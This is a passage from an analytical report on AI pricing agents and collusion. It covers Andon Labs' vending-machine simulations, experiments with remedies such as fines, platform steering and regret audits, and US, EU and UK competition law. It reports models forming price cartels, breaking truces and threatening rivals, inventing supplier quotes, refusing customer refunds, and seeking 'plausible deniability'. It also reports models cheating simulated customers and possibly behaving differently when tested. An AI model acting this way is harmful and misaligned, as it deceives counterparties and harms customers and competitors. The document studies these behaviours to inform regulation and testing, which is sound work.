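Most of the reasons for Opus 4.8's poor results had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, probably because it then filled its working memory more slowly and forgot less. Only its weak bargaining might be a result of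 honesty. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted, and presumably did so partly by inventing quotes.

When Opus 4.8 did fix prices, it backed the agreement with threats. After one deal, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When another seller charged less, Opus 4.8 warned that the seller "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom" and asked it to restore the agreed prices. This shows that the model understood that a cartel has to deter its members from undercutting each other, though not that it would have carried out the threat.

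Opus 4.8 also wrote about whether it might be punished. Before joining one cartel, it wrote that competitors could report unfair behaviour but that nothing in the simulation prohibited coordinating prices. It turned down another because that was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". If Opus 4.8's notes reflect its reasons, a credible penalty should deter it from colluding.

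### Fable 5 and plausible deniability

Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 finished behind both. It was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed a price-fixing cartel in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and more than twice the share of them concerned coordination, which implies about twelve times as many emails about coordination. Fable 5 may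 therefore have formed more cartels partly because it emailed its rivals more.

Fable 5 knew it was proposing price-fixing. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, when rivals kept undercutting it by pennies, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Human cartels use euphemisms too, but this is weak evidence that Fable 5 copied them, because anyone who wants to fix prices and knows it is illegal has a reason to call it something else.

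Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses to do depends on how easily someone could detect the act rather than how much harm it does. That would be a worrying form of incentive reasoning. But Fable 5's developers may have trained it on more examples of fraud than of price-fixing, in which case the pattern would not be evidence that detection matters.

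### A floor of $2.15

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, averaged $11,182 when operating alone, a record at the time. It did less well against rivals. The Japanese site TechFeed reports final Arena balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Nobody told Kimi K3 for a week that one truce had ended. Opus 5 once noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against such agreements, but then suggested minimum prices and a division of products between sellers.

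GPT-5.6 Sol started the first of these cartels. It proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked for a fine or a disqualification, although it had broken the agreement first.

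The deal was fragile because Arena customers, according to Andon Labs, almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose they buy 30 bottles a day, all from the cheapest seller, and split their purchases evenly when prices are equal.

| Situation | Bottles sold by a seller | Its profit that day |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 10 | $6.50 |
| It charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 30 | $19.20 |
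| It charges $2.15, another $2.14 | 0 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | 10 | $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.51 | 10 | $0.10 |

Undercutting by a single cent earns an extra $12.70 on the first day. If the others match the new price and everyone stays there, the cheat is only 10 cents a day worse off than at the floor, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained in one. Matching, which deterred a 10 per cent cut between GPT-5.2 sellers in Tran and Yu's market, is almost no punishment here. If the others instead drop to $1.51, the cheat loses $6.40 a day and is worse off after two days. With a permanent price war as the penalty, keeping to the floor pays when

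$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{19.20-6.50}{19.20-0.10}\approx 0.66,$$

where $\delta$ now applies to one day. A model judged only on its final balance has no reason to discount at all, so the threat of a price war should be enough until the last two days of the year. In strict theory the agreement then unravels from the end, because nobody gains by keeping a promise that everyone is about to break.

GPT-5.6 Sol's undercut therefore made sense if it expected the others only to match its price, and Opus 5 did only match it. If Opus 5 had cared only about the next day's sales, it would have charged $2.13. Perhaps it hoped to save the truce.

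But undercutting a competitor by one cent is also a very common retail habit, and in this market the habit and the calculation lead to the same price. They would lead to different prices in a market where customers don't all buy from the cheapest seller. In the worked example, the best undercut from the monopoly price was about 26 cents, and a one-cent cut would have added almost nothing to profit.

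### Newer models that did not collude

In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three more models. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded in the four Arena games they played against each other. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Collusion in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
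| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Took part in all six games |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | None |

The three sellers in the September games ended with about $26,600 between them, compared with about $17,600 in July. This is partly because the later models are better at the job, but Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran alone and still ended with more in the Arena. The July cartels didn't make their members rich. The sellers broke so many truces that they can't have spent much of the year at the agreed prices.

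All three September models lied to suppliers, however. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed its last distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model Andon Labs has caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned the most of any model when alone, at $15,515.

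### What a competition lawyer would call it

Most of what the models did has a familiar counterpart in business.

| Conduct | Models | Business counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on minimum prices | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Price-fixing |
| Dividing products or customers between sellers | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Market division |
| Wholesale discounts for rivals that keep to certain retail prices | Opus 5 | Resale price maintenance |
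| Planning to make a rival depend on it for stock | Fable 5 | Control of a rival's supplies |
| Sending rivals to expensive suppliers | Opus 4.6 | Raising rivals' costs |
| Selling at a high markup to a rival that has run out | Opus 4.6 | Exploiting a shortage |
| Inventing quotes from other suppliers | Most Claude models, Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol | Misrepresentation in bargaining |

Exploiting a shortage is the mildest of these tactics. A shop that runs out of chocolate bars will usually have to pay more than wholesale to buy some from the shop next door, but it can refuse the offer.

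Opus 5 was supposed to run one vending machine, but it began supplying its rivals wholesale. It offered them discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. This resembles resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer tells shops what to charge, except that Opus 5 also competed with the shops it supplied. The condition therefore worked as price-fixing, with loss of the discount as the penalty. Withdrawing a discount costs the supplier little, whereas a price war cuts its own margin, so this was a better way to enforce prices than anything in the experiments where agents could only set prices or talk.

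An agent with suppliers, rivals and a profit goal could work out most of these practices for itself, so the best sign of copying is a practice that did not fit the market. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 priced a can of Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales had stopped, writing about "premium positioning". That is sensible marketing advice for a product that customers believe is better, but the rival machines sold the same can, and customers almost always bought the cheapest. Like GPT-4's imaginary production team, this looks like business language applied where it made no sense, and in this case the language also seems to have determined the price.

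### Was any of it predatory pricing?

Reports of the Arena are full of price wars and threats, but economists and courts don't count all such conduct as predatory. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, a firm prices predatorily if it sells below an appropriate measure of its cost and has a realistic prospect of recouping the losses later, by charging more once the rival has left or given in. If the firm never recoups its losses, customers benefit from the lower prices.

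GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $2.14 was 64 cents above the wholesale cost, so it fails the first part of the test. Sol broke a promise, but the price cut was ordinary and left customers slightly better off. Opus 4.8 made threats of the kind a cartel uses to discipline a member, although they sound more predatory than Sol's price cut because they relied on having deeper reserves than the victim. Opus 4.8 demanded that the other seller raise its price, not that it leave the market.

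Predatory pricing would also be hard to make profitable in this simulation. If two sellers share the 30 customers at $2.15, each earns $9.75 a day. If one of them drops its price to $1.49, a cent below cost, it takes all the customers but loses 30 cents a day. A rival that still has its $500 and sells nothing can pay the $2 daily fee for 250 days and goes out of business on day 261. By then the low price has cost the predator about $2,620 in losses and forgone profit. Having the market to itself at $2.15 for the remaining 104 days brings in only about $1,010 extra. To break even, it would have to charge about $2.67 and keep every customer. A rival that had spent most of its cash on stock would fail much sooner, so the tactic could work for a seller with a weak rival and a lot of time left.

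Raising a rival's costs is cheaper than selling at a loss to undercut it. If a competitor pays $2.00 a bottle because Opus 4.6 sent it to the wrong wholesaler, Opus 4.6, which pays $1.50, can take every customer at $1.99 and still earn 49 cents a bottle. Fable 5 similarly planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", which would let it dictate the competitor's prices. The plan was predatory in the broad sense because it was meant to weaken a rival, but Fable 5 could have profited from it without first driving the rival out.

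### A harsh goal in a world the models knew was simulated

An obvious defence of the models is that they did what Andon Labs asked. Andon Labs scored them only on money and, in the prompt used with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, told them to do whatever it takes. In the Arena games with Claude Mythos Preview, less profitable agents also faced a threat of shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises what Anthropic's documentation of the model says about the company.

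If the threat works as intended, it gives agents a reason to outearn each other, which the final balance alone does not. When only the most profitable agents survive, a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally improves no agent's chance of survival. An agent can get ahead by talking the others into a high price and then undercutting it, selling them stock at a markup, or sending them to a bad supplier. One would therefore expect agents competing for rank to break truces. If the games with Opus 5 used the same wording, its 11 broken truces seem to reflect a correct reading of the rules more than treachery.

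The instruction may be a necessary part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because models with the same aim behaved very differently. For example, GPT-5.5 refunded its customers and Opus 4.7 didn't. Testing the same models with an instruction to make money within the law would be easy and would give firms a much better idea of what to expect from an agent with ordinary instructions.

The models also often identified their situation as a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that would never cheat a real customer might cheat a simulated one, much as people bluff at cards. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson accepts that the conditions are artificial, but says people can usually tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models can. That seems right, but a model may also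 behave better when its situation looks like a test, so the simulation could overstate or understate real misconduct. Andon Labs also publishes its prompt and findings, so later models may have been trained on reports of earlier models' cartels before taking the same test.

### What changed from one version to the next

The Claude models' behavior changed direction more than once within months. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 colluded and lied, Opus 4.8 colluded less and stopped lying, Fable 5 colluded more and lied again, Opus 5 colluded in every game, and Opus 5.5 never colluded. The business text in their pretraining is unlikely to have changed so much, and in both directions, in so short a time. Anthropic doesn't publish enough to rule that out, but post-training is the more likely cause, as it is for the large difference in how often the two DeepSeek models proposed cartels.

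Andon Labs thinks that models learn bad conduct when their training environments reward it, but make excuses to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. Fable 5's notes fit this explanation well. But it is a guess about training that Andon Labs did not carry out, and it relies on the models' reasoning, which has been a poor guide to conduct in other experiments.

The difference in opponents is a bigger problem for the comparison than the number of games. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a split that would have about a one in 200 chance of occurring if both were equally inclined to collude. But a cartel needs partners, and Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor itself, while Opus 5.5 played against two models that didn't collude either. The thirty or so refusals are better evidence of a change in the model, because they don't depend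 on what the other models would have done.

Opus 5.5 kept considering a cartel, so it evidently retained its knowledge of what one is. Its developers therefore changed how the model uses its knowledge of business without having to remove that knowledge. This supports post-training as a remedy, at least for conduct as easy to recognise as a proposal to fix prices.

Opus 5.5 turned down cartels, but it still invented quotes when dealing with suppliers and refused refunds to customers. Opus 5's behavior had been similarly uneven. Anthropic announced it as the least deceptive of its recent models, and days later the press reported Andon Labs' findings, including that it paid a total of $8.54 in refunds over six simulated years. A firm that wants to know how an agent will treat rivals, suppliers and customers would have to test each of these separately, and repeat the tests with every new version.

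## Measures tried against collusion by pricing agents

The right remedy depends on why the agents behave as they do. If they are copying a business practice, the remedy is different training text, prompts or post-training. If they are following a fixed rule, they need better market information. If they are reasoning about incentives, the remedy is to change which strategies are profitable. Whether a measure works is therefore also evidence about the cause, provided the measure changes only one of these things.

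Few experiments have tested whether better market information reduces collusion. As a preliminary check, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gave its model the demand formula for a single round, and the model's prices came within 5 per cent of the correct ones. The formula would help a seller that misreads its market, but it could also help a patient seller find the monopoly price. Fine-tuning on moral choices lowered prices, though perhaps for unrelated reasons. Most other experiments have changed the prompt, the payoffs or the set of sellers.

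### A warning, a penalty and a third seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three measures in the market from the worked example. The sellers were copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and received either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt from the GPT-4 experiment. Garra ran each combination of measure and prompt seven times.

The simplest measure added a warning to the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise lasting high prices. Another added a third seller, a program that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. The remaining measure was a penalty that the agents knew nothing about. They saw only their profit after the deduction:

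$$\tilde\pi_{i,t}=\pi_{i,t}-\phi_t X_{i,t},\qquad X_{i,t}=0.9\,X_{i,t-1}+0.15\,\max(0,\;p_{i,t}-1.473)\,q_{i,t}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the seller's profit before the penalty, $q$ is the number of units it sells, and $X$ is a running total of its overcharges, with older ones counting for less and less. The chance of detection, $\phi$, is 0.02 when the price index has averaged 0.2 or less over the last 25 rounds. Above that, it rises by 0.08 for each additional 0.1 on the index, and rapid price increases add to it.

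If both sellers charge the monopoly price for a long time, $X$ settles at about 24.7 and $\phi$ at 0.66. Each seller then loses 16.3 of its 33.75 profit to the penalty. The remaining 17.4 is less than the 22.3 that a competing seller earns, so a full cartel is no longer more profitable than competing. A moderate cartel still is, because at a price of 1.65 each seller would keep about 26.9 after the penalty.

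These are the results with the profit prompt. The last column is what each seller would earn, before any penalty, if both charged the average price.

| Measure | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 31.2 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 26.6 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 23.7 |
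| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 12.4 |

With the undercutting prompt, the sellers charged less than the competitive price on average even without any measure, so there was little to correct.

The hidden penalty provides the most useful evidence about the cause. Earlier experiments removed the incentive by rewriting the goal, so the agents may have just obeyed the new wording. Here the prompt stayed the same and only the payoffs changed, yet prices fell almost to the competitive level. An agent copying a business practice or applying a constant markup would have had no reason to change its price. However, the agents may have just noticed that high prices were earning less than before, without reasoning about punishment by a rival. Sellers that coordinated well would have stopped lowering their prices at about 1.65, but these agents went well below that.

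With seven runs, this is still tentative. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between seven of seven runs and three of seven about one time in fourteen. Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts under each measure, not the measures with each other.

The warning may have partly worked because the agents were obeying the prompt, but agents that believed in the fines would also have had a reason to charge less. Charging less costs a seller only the profit from overcharging. The hidden penalty took an average of 4.7 per cent of profits with the profit prompt. It took 1.6 per cent with the undercutting prompt, because a few of those runs ended above the competitive price.

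Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, but partly through ordinary competition. Its presence alone cuts the competitive price for the other two from 1.47 to 1.39, and each would earn only about 13.9 at that price. They actually earned even less on average, which neither collusion nor good reasoning about incentives can explain. Using this measure in a real market would also require someone to run a business that charges random prices. Garra tested all three measures on one model in one market.

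Under the hidden penalty, some agents wrote about maintaining stable coordination at around $1.47, the competitive price. Researchers, including Tran and Yu, have found that a model's written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

### A written ban and a system of fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared an unenforced ban on collusion with rules backed by automatic fines. They used the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where two firms choose how much to produce of two products. Each product sells for $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it that the two firms produce. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

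If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can produce 60 units, sell them at $70 each and earn $1,800 a round. This division of the market is not stable by itself, because either firm could earn another $200 a round by also making 20 units of its rival's product.

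The written ban prohibited firms from coordinating quantities, dividing the market or restricting output. It included a warning that their decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it. In the enforced version, a program checked the quantities each round for signs of collusion, such as specialisation and simultaneous changes. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a firm from the market, and firms that went back to making both products could earn relief.

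The study ran each version 90 times, pitting GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other. It graded collusion mainly by how much the firms specialised. A firm that competes rather than colludes puts 64 per cent of its output into its cheaper product, and a run counted as severe collusion if, for example, a firm put more than about 84 per cent into one product.

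| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | $76,711 |
| Monitoring and fines | 5.6% | 24.4% | $66,815 |

A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. Fines reduced collusion in all six pairings of models and lowered the sellers' profit by 16 per cent.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the fines with a simple condition. Collusion stops paying when

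$$pS\ge\Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the monitor acts, $S$ is the resulting loss and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. In this market $\Delta\pi$ is 1,800 − 1,444 = $356 a round. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57 per cent of rounds. At the highest rate, 20 per cent is enough.

The enforced version changed the instructions as well as adding fines, so this result is weaker support for incentive reasoning than it looks. Every round, each firm received a notice of its current status, and firms under review or paying fines were told to "diversify across commodities". The written ban came with no such ongoing advice. An obedient agent might have followed the notices without any fines, and a version with notices alone would test this. The agents didn't avoid penalties from the start, since the system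 issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

The monitor also looked for much the same signs that the study used to grade collusion, so two firms that each made a little of both products could have kept prices high and still been graded as showing little collusion. Profits fell, which suggests this was uncommon, though the fines account for part of the drop.

GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the written ban than without it, but this doesn't mean that models ignore bans in general. The prompt against collusion in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* made the same model charge less than the competitive price. A ban on high prices may be easier to follow than a ban on specialising, because even a competing firm should make more of the product it makes cheaply. The team chose the size of the fines through trial runs in this same market and has not tested them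 with more than two firms or with firms that can talk to each other.

### Steering buyers to the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can make price cuts more profitable by giving sellers who cut their prices more exposure to buyers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies platforms that do this.

In an extreme version of steering, applied to the market from the worked example, the platform shows buyers only the cheaper product and alternates between the sellers if their prices are equal. The price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit falls from 1.925 to 1.80, at which each seller earns 0.276 a round. A seller that charges slightly less gets every buyer and earns 0.552. If undercutting then drives the price down to cost permanently, holding the price is worthwhile only when the discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with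 0.39 without steering.

Patient sellers could still collude under this rule, for instance by taking turns as the cheaper one. Johnson and colleagues found something similar. In theory, simple steering rules can help buyers a great deal even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learners, however, large benefits sometimes required rules that considered past behaviour and treated sellers unequally, which kept the programs from rotating customers and splitting the profits. For example, a platform could keep favouring a seller for some time after it cuts its price, so that its rival cannot punish it by matching.

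Steering should work on sellers that respond to profit, as Q-learners do, but would have little effect on a seller with a fixed markup. The closest evidence for language models is the vending-machine simulation, where buyers were just as sensitive to price and models still formed cartels, though they often broke them. A real platform would also have to consider that showing buyers only one product takes away their choice.

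### Mixing different sellers

If similar agents coordinate easily, prices should be lower in a market where the agents differ from each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested several kinds of difference between two sellers, with ten runs of each.

| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient copies of one model | 1.801 | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.775 | 21% |
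| A patient and a short-sighted copy | 1.619 | 10% |
| Two copies, one with less market data | 1.576 | 7% |
| A model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% |
| A model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% |

Pairing models of different sizes barely changed the price, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle on one. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. *Institutional AI*, which reported the previous experiment, also found no reliable benefit from mixing models from different companies, and in Lee's four-seller markets the effect depended on which models competed. Mixing models therefore looks like a poor remedy by itself. These results also count against the idea that prices are high mainly because copies of the same model conform to each other.

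The Q-learners seem to have lowered prices much more, but part of the difference comes from how the study reported the prices. These sellers did not settle within 1,000 rounds, so the table gives the lower of their two final prices, while the other rows give averages. A Q-learner that is still learning may also choose many prices at random, which would disrupt any rival's pricing strategy.

Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one is a better test of incentives. The threat of later retaliation can't stop a seller that ignores the future from undercutting, so two good reasoners should end up at the competitive price of 1.473. The price fell, but only about two thirds of the way there from the monopoly price. In one run the study describes in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60, although the best reply for a single round was 1.55.

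Withholding data works by making price cuts harder to detect. If a rival notices a cut with probability $\rho$, the discount factor needed for collusion becomes

$$\delta\ge\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^M+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}.$$

With the profits from the worked example, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.39 when the rival notices every price cut, 0.56 when it notices half of them and 0.87 when it notices one in ten. The sellers' prompts gave a discount factor of 0.95, so in theory even very poor monitoring would have been enough for collusion. Prices still fell a long way, which suggests that the seller without its rival's price history had also lost a price to follow. Withholding this history is most useful where firms negotiate prices privately and share them through a common data service.

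### Judging a seller by its regret

A regulator may not know why a seller charges a high price, but it can ask whether another price would have earned the seller more at the time. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit based on this forgone profit, which they call regret:

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Bigr].$$

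In round $t$, the seller charged $p_t$ and had cost $c$. The function $x_t$ gives the quantity it would have sold at any price, given its rivals' actual prices. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price the seller used with another. The seller's regret is the most that any such rule would have raised its profit, and it passes the audit if its regret shrinks towards zero as it learns.

Two sellers that always charge the monopoly price of 1.925 each earn 0.337 a round. Either could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66 instead, so each seller's regret is 0.074. Regret is zero when both charge the competitive price.

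Hartline and colleagues let the replacement price vary with the price charged, because otherwise a seller with private information could hide its collusion. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as Seller 2. This earns Seller 1 about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than any single price would have earned, so it would pass a simpler audit that only made that comparison. The full audit detects that if Seller 1 had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, its profit from those sales would have risen from 0.158 to 0.171 per customer.

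The audit depends heavily on what the regulator knows about costs. When the regulator knows only a range, it has to use the cost in that range most favorable to the seller. In the worked example, two sellers at the monopoly price would have no regret if their cost were 1.53 instead of 1, so a regulator that could not rule out 1.53 would have to clear them. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirms in experiments that its audit may miss prices above the competitive level when the regulator knows very little about costs.

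The regulator also has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. For the original audit, a seller therefore has to try every price occasionally and record how likely it was to choose each one. Hartline and colleagues prove that a good pricing program can do this with little loss of profit. The refined version drops the requirement to try every price.

Measuring regret does little to show why a seller failed the audit. Sellers that deter each other from cutting prices would fail, but so would a seller that copied a bad pricing habit or misread its market. The GPT-5.2 sellers that got stuck at 2.56 would have failed even though they earned less than competing firms. The audit can therefore help find harmful prices whatever their cause, but a regulator would need a test like Tran and Yu's forced price cuts to choose between fixing the software and penalising its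 owner. Both audits could be run on the language-model markets described so far, because the experimenters know the costs and the demand formula exactly.

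## Competition law when software sets the price

Competition law does not forbid high prices in themselves. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide a market are illegal per se, meaning that courts do not consider their purpose or effect. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

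Sellers that reach the same high price without an agreement generally break no law, even if they follow each other's prices closely. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it covers most of what economists mean by tacit collusion. Cartels rarely leave a signed contract, so American courts accept circumstantial evidence of an agreement, but parallel prices alone are not enough. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three kinds of further evidence, known as plus factors: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

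European Union law prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice described these practices as coordination that stops short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The firms must still have some contact, directly or through someone else. One message about future prices can be enough if the recipient stays in the market and does not distance itself from the message. A firm that only observes its rivals and adapts to them does not break the law. UK law uses the same concept.

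### Two agents that only watch prices

The GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' market could see each other's prices but could not communicate. If two real shops used them, probably neither shop would be liable in the United States, however high the prices went. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut to discourage the next one, which a human manager may legally do.

The result is the same if each shop knows that the other uses similar software. *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had bought the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit held that even if every hotel had known what its competitors were using, that would not have been illegal without an agreement to use it.

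A claimant would therefore need to find an agreement between people at the two firms about their agents, such as an understanding that both would use a certain prompt or, if the agents are Q-learners, start the same program at the same moment.

European law leads to much the same result, though a firm that publicly announced how its agent would respond to price cuts would face more legal risk, because the announcement could count as contact with rivals. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has also warned about "predictable agent" behaviour, in which algorithms that react predictably to market events make tacit coordination easier, according to Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices*. This concern gives the CMA a reason to monitor a market, but it does not make tracking a rival's prices an offence.

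### Two agents that email a price floor

The closest decided case involves an agreement between people. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* recounts how, in 2016, the CMA pursued two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon who had agreed not to undercut each other and had set their repricing software to undercut everyone else. When the software failed, employees complained to each other by email, and their complaints made the agreement explicit.

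In the vending-machine simulation, the agents also made the agreements themselves. For example, the other agents accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's price floor of $2.15, and GPT-5.6 Sol then undercut it. If managers had done this, the agreement would have been illegal per se, and undercutting the floor would not have been a defence. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Gibson* that an agreement between competitors restrains trade even if they follow it imperfectly.

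The firms that deployed the agents are the obvious defendants, but a claimant would have to address what those firms knew. American courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds", which is hard to apply to two programs whose owners never read the emails. However, companies can already be liable for what their employees do. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld an antitrust conviction although the hotel's purchasing agent had acted against company policy. Software is not an employee, so a court would have to extend that rule. The case would be much easier if a manager had seen the emails and let them continue. A criminal case would be harder because prosecutors have to prove intent, and perhaps no person intended to collude.

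In the EU, a company can be liable for what an authorised employee agreed to, even if its managers knew nothing about it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, like an employee or an outside consultant, so the firm cannot escape liability by blaming the algorithm.

The model's developer would be harder to hold liable. The Ninth Circuit treated a licence for pricing software as an ordinary sales contract. By the same reasoning, selling access to a general-purpose model does not make OpenAI or Anthropic a party to agreements between its customers' agents.

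Suppose instead that one agent proposes the floor and the other never replies but raises its price to $2.15 that afternoon. US agencies have argued that an invitation to act together can be enough if the other firm's conduct shows acceptance, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust implications of algorithmic pricing* (2025) explains. The agencies made this argument about competitors that sign up with the same software company. It seems stronger here, because one agent named a price and the other then charged it.

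### One vendor's agent for several rivals

Lawyers compare competitors that all deal with one supplier to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without that agreement, there is no price-fixing between competitors. Two appeals courts have ruled on complaints about pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn, and reached opposite results.

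| | Las Vegas hotels (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City hotels (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the hotels agreed with each other | Dropped on appeal | Central to the appeal |
| Claim that the software used rivals' confidential data | No | Yes |
| Period over which hotels adopted it | About 10 years | 14 years |
| Recommendations accepted | 90% | About 90% |
| Overriding a recommendation | Staff needed permission | Only in extreme circumstances, and the software scored each hotel on it |
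| Result | Dismissed | Can proceed |

Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette* calls this an arguable split between the courts, while Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes it to the different facts in the complaints. The second reading fits the rulings better. The Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and both complaints included the high acceptance rate. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement can survive early dismissal only if the software pools competitors' confidential data.

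Neither ruling decides what the hotels did. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported, so that dismissal stands. The Atlantic City plaintiffs still have to prove their case, including their claim that each hotel counted on its rivals not to cut their rates and knew that the recommendations drew on those rivals' data.

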